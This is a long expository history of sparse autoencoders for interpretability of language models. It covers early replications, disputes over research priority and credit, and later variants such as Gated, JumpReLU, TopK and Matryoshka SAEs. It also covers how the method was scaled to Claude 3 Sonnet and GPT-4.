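On close examination, the team found differences between the three base64 latents, which had looked like duplicates. One responded more to letters and another to digits. This difference matters for prediction because the tokeniser usually merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is rarely followed by another. The third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

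Other cases are harder to accept as features. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator". A larger dictionary had related latents for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "dataset", and in abstract algebra, which promoted "subgroup". Some latents also merged, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

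Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there was an ideal set of features, which an SAE of unlimited size would find. Similar features would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would cover each cluster with one broad latent. The exact dictionary size would then matter little, and in their LessWrong summary they called it a "knob" for choosing how finely to look at the model. But they also considered that some features might vary continuously instead of being separate directions, in which case one could keep dividing them forever and there would be no correct number of features.

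The L1 penalty may also cause some of the splitting. Suppose the model has one feature for "the" and another for physics, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. An SAE that represents them separately has a penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent for "the" in physics, pointing halfway between them, can rebuild the same activation at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. With 100 words and 100 subjects, there are 200 separate features but 10,000 pairs, too many for a small dictionary. A larger dictionary can include more of the pairs, even if the model never represented them as units.

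Bricken and colleagues recognised this risk but believed that the model really had some of these narrow features, because they would let it make sharper predictions than adding a general effect of "the" to a general effect of physics. Narrow latents promote narrow sets of words, but this doesn't settle whether the model has narrow features. In a one-layer model the effects of directions add, so a latent that combined "the" and physics would also promote physics nouns.

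Later evidence weighs against the idea of one correct dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different latents. But they also cite a result showing that the unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction.

### Checking the work without referees

No conference reviewed the paper, but Bricken and colleagues made it unusually easy to check. They published interactive pages for every latent in 90 dictionaries, showing examples from different activation levels and the tokens each latent promoted. Readers could view the latents in random order rather than rely on the team's choice. The team also trained the language models on the Pile instead of Anthropic's private data so that others could reproduce the work. They took comments from outside researchers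 before publication, thanked Cunningham, Riggs Smith, Huben and Ewart among others, and credited Sharkey's team for its early focus on SAEs.

As with *Toy Models*, Anthropic invited outside researchers to publish comments below the paper. Nanda contributed a replication, which *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) describes at length. To test whether the method worked elsewhere, Nanda used a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, a different activation function and different training text. Training an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. Nanda released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and some rough code, and disclosed a bug that had left the decoder directions with varying lengths.

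The main results held up. The SAE recovered 92% of the loss, and six of the first eight latents Nanda looked at, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable. About 92% of the latents were spread over many neurons, and only 4% came mostly from a single neuron. This supported Anthropic's claim that SAEs find something other than neurons, though it doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units for studying computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since made a case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

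Nanda also noticed that three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP activations can't affect the rest of the model, because the layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Anthropic's model has the same ratio. An SAE trained on the neurons therefore uses much of its capacity on information that never reaches the rest of the model. Nanda suggested training on the layer's output instead.

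Roughly 60% of the latents in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar cluster of rare, uninterpretable latents, and suspected that it partly explained why Huben's latents in June had split into well-matched and unmatched groups. Nanda found that nearly all the rare latents had the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their average, while their decoder directions varied widely. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Removing them barely changed the loss recovered. When Nanda trained another SAE from a different random start, its rare latents shared nearly the same encoder direction as the first SAE's, with a similarity of 0.96. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant, but thought this agreement made it unlikely to be an artefact.

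A reader suggested that these latents were slowly dying. A useless latent does least harm if it almost never fires, so training would push all such latents towards whichever direction kept them inactive on nearly all the data. They would still fire very rarely, because a latent is only updated when it fires. In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and identified the direction. The rare latents had almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracted a fixed bias from its input, those neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, which could act as an extra negative bias and keep the latents from firing. The L1 penalty had been killing the latents before they learned to represent anything useful. Two SAEs had learned almost exactly the same direction even though it was a by-product of training,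 so a match between SAEs is weak evidence on its own that a latent means something.

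## Who was first, and who received credit

By October 2023, two teams had published very similar work within three weeks of each other, and both named Conjecture's forum report as a forerunner. Who was first depends on which contribution is meant. Researchers had used dictionary learning on neural networks for years. The idea of using SAEs to undo superposition in language models was newer, and convincing evidence that it worked came later still.

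### Dictionary learning before 2022

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns that could build any patch of a natural photograph when combined a few at a time. Like an SAE's loss, their method balanced reconstruction error against a penalty on activity. It found short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Conjecture's researchers cited the 1996 paper when they introduced sparse coding. But Olshausen and Field were decomposing photographs, not the activations of an artificial network, and their goal was to explain the brain.

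Later researchers turned to word embeddings, and Bricken and colleagues list several of their papers. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues, and separately Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, used sparse coding to find linear structure in embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used dictionary learning on a similar problem. Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for this in 2018, so researchers were training SAEs on a network's representations of language at least four years before Conjecture's report.

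These papers did not look inside a model while it processed a text. An embedding table has one fixed vector per word, whatever the sentence. Sparse coding of the table might show that the vector for "die" mixes a German article with an English verb, but it can't show which of the two a given sentence contains, or what a model does with the word next.

Zeyu Yun and colleagues came much closer in 2021, when they applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Anthropic's researchers wrote in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes, that this had recovered many interpretable features. But Bricken and colleagues describe the dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer directions than the space had dimensions. If so, it could not test the superposition hypothesis. Yun and colleagues also wrote a year before *Toy Models* made superposition a research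 problem in AI safety.

Conjecture's researchers acknowledged that even their toy result had a partial precedent. In 2022, Whittington and colleagues had shown that autoencoders recover the true features of their data under certain constraints, including that activations be sparse and non-negative. Conjecture's SAEs met both constraints. The researchers did not mention Yun's paper or the work on word embeddings in their interim report.

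### September 2022 to October 2023

The other two claims to priority depend on events within about a year:

| Date | Who | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | A proposal to use dictionary learning, as one of three ways to deal with superposition |
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture | SAEs on toy data, with clear results, and on a six-layer language model, with unclear ones |
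| 30 April 2023 | Sharkey and colleagues | Readable latents from a tiny language model, with no baseline |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | Notes announcing a focus on dictionary learning, with no decision yet on SAEs |
| 2 June 2023 | Cunningham and Riggs Smith | A replication of the toy result, with open code |
| 16 June 2023 | Cunningham and Riggs Smith | A replication on a small transformer |
| 5 July 2023 | Riggs Smith | A claim of more than 600 monosemantic latents in Pythia-70M |
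| 17 July 2023 | Cunningham | A comparison of SAE latents with neurons, PCA and ICA |
| 15 September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | The preprint, which added a causal test |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | *Towards Monosemanticity* |

Conjecture was the first to publish on SAEs as a remedy for superposition in language models. Its interim report was a direct response to Elhage and colleagues, who had suggested the general approach three months earlier.

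Conjecture may not have been the first to try it. Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's dictionary learning project, commented on the report that Anthropic had been "working on very similar things" and was also training autoencoders by gradient descent. The team had used simpler synthetic data, with equally common and uncorrelated features. It had also tried one-layer networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the feature directions were easy to visualise there. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the same starting point. Hume added that the team had not looked at any of Conjecture's three signs of success. No public record shows which group trained an SAE first.

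It is partly a matter of taste when the results on language models became convincing. Sharkey himself found the December results underwhelming, and the April ones had no baseline. Cunningham's comparison of 17 July, 11 weeks before Anthropic's paper, was the first to include baselines, but it covered few directions and had no causal test. The September preprint added a causal test, 19 days before Anthropic's paper. If a comparison with other methods and a causal test are enough, Cunningham's group was first. A stricter reader might ask for an MLP layer with many more interpretable latents than neurons, which superposition predicts and Anthropic was the first to show.

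### How independent were the teams?

The teams knew about each other's work and influenced each other. Conjecture's researchers thanked Trenton Bricken, later a lead author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for comments on the interim report. They had also tried denoising autoencoders because of a paper by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, published in 2023 as *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, which found that adding noise to a network's inputs makes its activations sparse. One of the paper's two supervisors was Olshausen, whose 1996 paper Conjecture had cited. By June 2023, Bricken was at Anthropic and had reproduced Conjecture's toy experiment. According to the contributions statement in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken first implemented SAEs for the project and argued for using them.

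The notes of May 2023 are the best evidence of what Anthropic took from Conjecture, because the team wrote them before it knew how the work would turn out. The researchers thanked Sharkey's team for helpful comments and used its MMCS metric, but their own synthetic experiments used an older dictionary learning algorithm. They had some worries about such algorithms, and thought these worries pointed towards "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But they had also found SAEs fragile and sensitive to their settings. Five months before publishing, Anthropic had not yet decided to use SAEs, and Conjecture's work was one of the arguments for them.

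In October, Bricken and colleagues were fairly generous in crediting earlier work. They wrote that Sharkey's team deserved credit for focusing on dictionary learning, and especially on SAEs, when Anthropic had been exploring them as only one of several approaches. They also called Cunningham's project a parallel investigation and cited the June and July forum posts individually. Their account fits the earlier record well, except that they wrongly said Sharkey's team had used a one-layer transformer, which makes the earlier experiment sound more like Anthropic's own than it was. The model in the interim report had six layers, as did the smaller model in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. The mistake may have arisen because Conjecture had trained each SAE on a single layer.

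A few days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben compared the two papers and wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but did not know how directly Conjecture's report had inspired Anthropic. Huben believed that each team had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other, and saw the two papers as a form of replication. One reader called the two papers a case of multiple discovery.

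The two teams' work seems to have been only partly independent. Both had read the proposal in *Toy Models* and the same interim report, and they had exchanged comments. But they wrote their own code, studied different language models, and mostly trained their SAEs on different parts of those models. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the results did not come from a quirk of one team's set-up, but much weaker evidence that two groups would have arrived at SAEs without any contact.

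### Conjecture's quick publishing

In his review of the interim report, Sharkey estimated that it had probably brought forward Anthropic's line of research on superposition by 0.1 to 4 months, which he considered a win. Both ends of that range are believable. Anthropic was already training autoencoders when the report appeared, so the report might have sped up its work by only a few days. But if the report helped persuade a hesitant team that SAEs were worth pursuing, it could have sped up the work by months. The effect on Cunningham's group must have been larger, since its project began as a replication of Conjecture's toy experiment.

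Sharkey also used the review to defend Conjecture's former policy of putting out "quick, scrappy results" and caring more about their impact than their rigour. He thought the policy was partly vindicated because two teams had been able to take the method in complementary directions. He felt that some criticism of the policy had been undue, and that some of its benefits take longer to appear.

Some of that criticism had appeared in June 2023, in a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critique described the company's research as low in quality. It argued that Conjecture's posts often left assumptions and evidence unclear, that the evidence was frequently cherry-picked, and that the bar for publishing was so low that readers had trouble finding the valuable work. One commenter replied that early publication lets other people criticise research sooner, which usually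 improves it. The commenter also thought it unfair to judge a lab aiming for rare successes by its early output, because such a lab will have little to show until it succeeds.

The interim report supports Sharkey's side. The critique appeared ten days after Cunningham and Riggs Smith posted their first replication, when nobody could yet tell how much would come of it. The report also stated its uncertainty very openly, so the complaint about unclear evidence doesn't fit it well. However, one success picked out in hindsight can't show that the policy was good on average. Showing that would require counting all the quick posts that led nowhere and the time people spent reading them. The interim report also caused problems, since many people took its figure of 100,000 features too seriously and others had to rebuild the code.

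Being early did not guarantee recognition either. During the same LessWrong review, a reader mistook the interim report for a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey pointed out that both the report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out too early to be reproductions. The reader apologised for confusing the chronology and added, "So I'm now more impressed with this paper." The corrected comment calls the report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on", which goes further than Anthropic's own description of parallel work.

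### How later papers cite the work

Cunningham and colleagues' paper is cited in several ways. The preprint lists Cunningham first, so people who cite it write "Cunningham et al., 2023", as some papers still do long after the conference. The ICLR record lists Huben first, so people who copy its ready-made reference cite "Huben et al., 2024". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, write "Cunningham et al., 2024", which combines the preprint's author order with the conference year.

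Readers may not realise that the names refer to one paper, and a citation index may count them separately. The year also affects which work appears to have come first. A paper labelled 2024 looks like a follow-up to Anthropic's "Bricken et al., 2023", although the preprint came out earlier. Someone reading a reference list could easily make the same mistake as the LessWrong reader.

Later authors also tend to cite whichever paper described the exact version of the method they use, which is often Anthropic's. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) credits its baseline SAE to Bricken and colleagues. This is accurate, because the baseline subtracts a bias from the activations before encoding them, as Anthropic's did and Conjecture's did not. For another version, which keeps only a fixed number of latents active, it cites Makhzani and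 Frey (2013). But a reader who follows only the reference to Bricken and colleagues could easily conclude that work on SAEs for interpretability began in October 2023.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues when they introduce the SAE, and write that Anthropic's promising results "inspired a flurry of followup work". They are probably right, because Anthropic's paper was more detailed than anything before it and, as they observe, work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the field. Citations mostly reflect who persuaded others to take up the method, which is a separate question from who published first.

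### Did the safety community overlook earlier research?

Some researchers thought the dispute was too narrow because it left out people outside AI safety who had studied language models for years. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT who posts as scasper, was an early critic. He agreed with another forum user that reframing old ideas in new terms is sometimes productive. But he thought that the safety community's work on polysemanticity and superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity", and that researchers were doing redundant work in isolation.

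In their related-work section, Bricken and colleagues distinguish superposition from disentanglement, the closest academic field, which tries to separate the distinct factors behind a dataset. They argue that disentanglement typically looks for as many factors as the representation has dimensions, while superposition implies that there are more. Forcing each dimension to stand for one factor would therefore discard the remaining features. This difference is real, so superposition was not just a new name for disentanglement. But it doesn't distinguish their work from sparse coding, which had long allowed more directions than dimensions. Their work drew directly on sparse coding, as they acknowledged.

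Casper returned to the subject in *EIS XIII* in May 2024, after Anthropic published its next large SAE paper. He complained that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, cases where a neuron seems to have a clear meaning only because of the examples someone looked at. Casper thought Anthropic's methods were prone to such illusions, and that peer review, in which Anthropic did not take part, would normally catch such omissions. Most of the replies were about whether Anthropic had oversold its results. Some commenters blamed an investment firm for telling governments that interpretability was solved, and pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had not said this. These replies may be fair, but they don't address the omitted research.

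Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the neglect historically. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016, and had their own workshop from 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, where the approach was a real break with the usual methods. When Olah's colleagues turned to language in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and methods. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed wider publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

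When mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that this work reinvented or rediscovered existing tools. Much of the criticism concerned methods other than SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe do call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP, and cite seven papers from 2018 to 2023. The list is rather loose, since alongside Subramanian's sparse autoencoder it includes a paper by Nicola De Cao and colleagues on intervening in a model with masks, which is a different technique. The list shows that NLP researchers cared about sparsity, but not that they had already done what Conjecture did.

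Saphra and Wiegreffe's more useful point is that the newcomers could have learned some lessons sooner. NLP researchers had spent years on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Other critics found that a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that SAEs inherit many of these problems and need causal tests for the same reason. Bricken and colleagues had learned at least part of this lesson, since they used both controls and causal tests.

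The two communities may have stayed apart because they submitted papers to different venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers increasingly sent work to general machine learning conferences, but not to the venues that specialise in analysing language models. Cunningham and colleagues did the same. Referees at an NLP conference would have been more likely to know the papers on word embeddings. The NLP community was partly responsible, because its main association's restrictive preprint policy deterred some authors until the association changed it.

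According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This may justify their methods, but it doesn't answer a complaint about credit, because a paper can go deeper than earlier work and still need to cite it. Cunningham had addressed the complaint more directly in September 2023, when he admitted to a forum commenter that he had missed relevant papers.

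The groups have since mixed a good deal. By August 2024, Cunningham was writing interpretability notes with colleagues at Anthropic. Casper and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Saphra co-wrote the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), along with other NLP researchers and one researcher who works at both MIT and Anthropic.

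## Larger models and new training objectives at the labs, from 2024

The SAEs of 2023 had a known fault. The L1 penalty keeps most latents at zero, but it also makes the active ones too weak. In the one-latent example from the comments on Conjecture's report, the best guess for the number 2 was 1.5. For any positive number $a$, the SAE minimises

$$(a - x)^2 + \lambda x ,$$

and the minimum is at $x = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 1 loses half its size, and anything up to 0.5 disappears.

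Statisticians had known about this effect, called shrinkage, since the 1990s. On 16 February 2024, Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to it in a LessWrong post, *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, and proposed learning a correction factor for each latent after training. Within about five months, Google DeepMind published two new kinds of SAE and OpenAI published one, all designed to avoid the problem during training.

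### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

In a standard SAE, each encoder output decides whether a latent is active and also how strongly. The penalty is needed for the first decision but distorts the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder in two:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

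The left half is a gate that gives 1 or 0 for each latent, the right half gives the latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The two halves use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias, so a Gated SAE has slightly more weights than a standard one.

The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The DeepMind team therefore put the L1 penalty on the gate's values before the jump. They also added a loss term that trains those values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The copy is frozen so that these values, which the L1 penalty shrinks, don't affect the real decoder's directions.

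The extra term increases training compute by up to 50%, so the team compared Gated SAEs with standard ones that had 50% more latents. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Their reconstructions were also about the right size on average, while those of the standard SAEs were too small and shrank further as the penalty rose.

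Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard SAE, froze its directions and learned new scales and biases for its latents. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the SAE learn worse directions, which a correction after training, like Wright and Sharkey's, can't fix.

There was only weak evidence that people could understand the Gated latents better. Raters judged whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which type of SAE it came from. With answers scored from 0 to 2, the Gated latents did better by 0.13, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that the Gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability.

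Because the gate and the strength share their directions, a Gated SAE is equivalent to a standard one with a threshold on each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used the threshold directly. If $z$ is a latent's value before the nonlinear function, then

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

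Suppose $z$ is 2 when a feature is present and anything up to 0.5 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. A ReLU lets the interference through. Adding a bias of −0.5 removes it but turns the 2 into 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the interference and leaves the 2 unchanged.

The team also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents:

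$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0 .$$

This penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active latent, however strong its activation. With $\lambda = 1$, if a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, the loss is 1 when it outputs 2 and 4 when it is off, so it outputs the full 2. For an activation of 0.5, the loss is only 0.25 when the latent is off, so it stays off.

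L0 had seemed impossible to minimise by gradient descent because it changes in jumps. The team solved this by using the average loss over a large dataset, which changes smoothly because a small shift in a threshold affects only the few activations close to it. During training, they estimated the slope of this average from the activations in a narrow window around each threshold. The threshold falls if keeping those activations reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$ each, and rises otherwise.

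Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the model's predictions consistently better than Gated SAEs and as well as or slightly better than OpenAI's new TopK SAEs. They also took less compute to train than either. Five raters found all three types about equally interpretable. The team called its method "a mild improvement".

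### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

OpenAI's method was simpler and removed the penalty altogether. Gao and colleagues kept the $k$ largest values for each token and set the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$, instead of trying values of $\lambda$ until the SAE reaches the desired sparsity. In OpenAI's tests, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones at the same sparsity, and about as well as Gated ones. The advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the SAE.

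Gao and colleagues also tested for shrinkage. They kept the directions and the choice of active latents in trained SAEs fixed, then calculated the best strength for each active latent. The best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Even with the best strengths, ReLU SAEs still performed worse than TopK SAEs, which agrees with DeepMind's finding that shrinkage was only part of the problem.

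TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, although some tokens presumably need more than others. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a small change that fixes it. The SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. Suppose $k = 2$ and the values are 5, 4 and 3 for one token and 2, 1 and 0.5 for another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

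This makes a token's latents depend on the rest of the batch, which would make it harder to study a single text. After training, the SAE therefore becomes a JumpReLU SAE, with a fixed threshold equal to the smallest positive value kept in each batch, averaged over batches. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK. But when the reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, BatchTopK harmed the model's performance less than JumpReLU did only at $k = 16$.

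Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, address a different problem, the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had found in larger dictionaries. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues trained nested dictionaries together, so that the first few latents also have to work without the rest. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

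$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots, M\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first group of latents has to reconstruct every activation as well as it can on its own, which favours broad concepts, and later groups can add detail. This requirement usually makes the full reconstruction slightly less accurate. The researchers were willing to accept that, although most other new designs were meant to improve reconstruction accuracy.

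### The sparsity curve and its limits

That measure was a curve, because any SAE can reconstruct more accurately if it may use more latents. If one SAE recovers 92% of the loss with 50 active latents and another recovers 94% with 100, those two results don't show which method is better. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each type with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$. They plot L0 against the reconstruction error, the loss recovered (a measure from *Towards Monosemanticity*) or the rise in the language model's loss. One method beats another if it reconstructs better at every level of sparsity.

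But a better curve doesn't necessarily mean better latents. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token but explain nothing. Real SAEs can do this to a lesser degree. In the earlier example, a single latent for "the" in physics improves the curve because it reduces L0 from 2 to 1. Penalising L0 instead of L1 removes shrinkage but not the incentive to learn such latents.

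Researchers at Anthropic tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations and so shrinks them less. Templeton and colleagues report that it improved the measures they were tracking but made the latents less interpretable, and that they didn't know why.

In DeepMind's results, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. Cunningham and Tom Conerly had already noticed this for TopK in one of Anthropic's monthly notes in June 2024. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, fewer than 80 out of 131,072. However, 70 latents that are each active on a tenth of all tokens would add 7 to L0, which matters when the total is below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought that training JumpReLU SAEs to avoid these latents might move their curve back towards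 that of the Gated SAEs, which would mean that part of the improvement came from latents that are harder to interpret.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and argue that researchers cannot rank these methods by reconstruction alone. They cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 true features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with $k = 20$ but 23.4% with $k = 50$, although a larger $k$ normally makes reconstruction easier. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so a researcher could choose too large a $k$ without noticing.

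OpenAI's team tried to measure the quality of latents more directly. They checked whether single latents could predict the answers to 61 classification tasks, whether simple patterns of tokens could describe when a latent fired, and whether removing a latent affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three measures. With more active latents per token ($k$), however, the token patterns described the latents less well. The other two measures improved until $k$ came close to the width of the residual stream, so no single level of sparsity was best on all three.

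### Scaling Monosemanticity

By the spring of 2024, nobody had published convincing results for a widely used model. *Towards Monosemanticity* had studied a single layer with 512 neurons, so it was quite possible that the method would fail on a much larger model. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Cunningham was one of its authors, and his earlier group presented its own paper at ICLR that same month.

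Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream in the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They kept the ReLU and the L1 penalty but no longer fixed the length of each decoder direction. They multiplied each latent's activation by that length in the penalty, which serves the same purpose. The shrinkage remained, and they listed it as a limitation, saying it significantly harmed performance.

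They trained three SAEs:

| Latents | Dead after training | Live latents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

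The latents represented much more abstract things than those of the one-layer model. The most famous one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in code, including misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions, but not to misspelt words in English prose.

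Templeton and colleagues tested the effects of these latents by fixing them at chosen values while the model wrote, a method they called feature steering. With the bridge latent at ten times its observed maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the code error latent at three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a program that had no errors. When they set the same latent to a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

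These effects are hard to explain unless the directions are related to bridges and faulty code. The team had chosen the interpretations by looking at the texts that activated the latents, so steering tested them separately. But values several times above the maximum never occur naturally. Steering at such values shows what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from how the model uses it on ordinary text. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that an edit has an effect from explaining the unedited model's computation.

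The bridge and code error latents were hand-picked, so the team also looked at random samples. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 latents and 100 neurons, then tried to predict their activations, and did significantly better on the latents. Of the latents the team checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE had not just copied neurons.

Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often its name appeared in the training data, which was the most useful result for planning larger SAEs. An SAE had an even chance of including a concept if the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live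 latents, nearly a hundred times as many as the largest SAE had.

Anthropic's researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of identifying all the model's features. Like Conjecture in 2022, they expected that finding the rest across every layer would take more compute than training the model had, so they said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

They also acknowledged that they lacked a proper test, writing under the heading "Inability to Evaluate" that "it isn't really clear what the 'ground truth' objective is". They had chosen the sizes of their SAEs with scaling laws, which predict how the training loss falls as compute increases. These laws worked well, but the loss was only a proxy for interpretability, and the team could not say how much reconstruction error was worth accepting for more sparsity. The new paper showed that the method worked on a much larger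 model, but it did not solve this problem, which Bricken and colleagues had also faced.

Outsiders could check less of this work than of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary. Anthropic did not publish its size and left the units off some plots. Readers could browse the latents on interactive pages but could not train an SAE on the same model.

### OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4

OpenAI published a large SAE 16 days later, in the paper that introduced TopK to language models. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4's residual stream, taken five sixths of the way through the model. It had 16 million latents, about half as many as Anthropic's largest SAE. But only 7% of them were dead, so it probably had more live latents than Anthropic's, at around 15 million.

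Two changes kept the latents alive. OpenAI started training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so the latent already responded to what it could help reconstruct. It also added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones had missed. Without these measures, up to 90% of the latents died in some of its tests.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4 the SAE had captured by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring the model's loss. By the usual measure, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Bricken and colleagues had already warned that this measure can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Gao and colleagues suggested a measure that is much easier to interpret, the compute needed to train a model with the same loss from scratch. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that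 of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The reconstruction error fell steadily as the SAEs grew, but the scaling laws fitted the data much better if the team assumed that some error would always remain. The team suggested that part of the activations might be noise or might have some structure other than sparse directions. Conjecture had raised both possibilities in 2022 to explain its poor results. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error less than it did for smaller models.

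The OpenAI team reported that many of the latents' randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that better methods and larger SAEs would fix this. They also used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private but released its code, a set of SAEs for the much smaller GPT-2, and a website for browsing the latents of both models.

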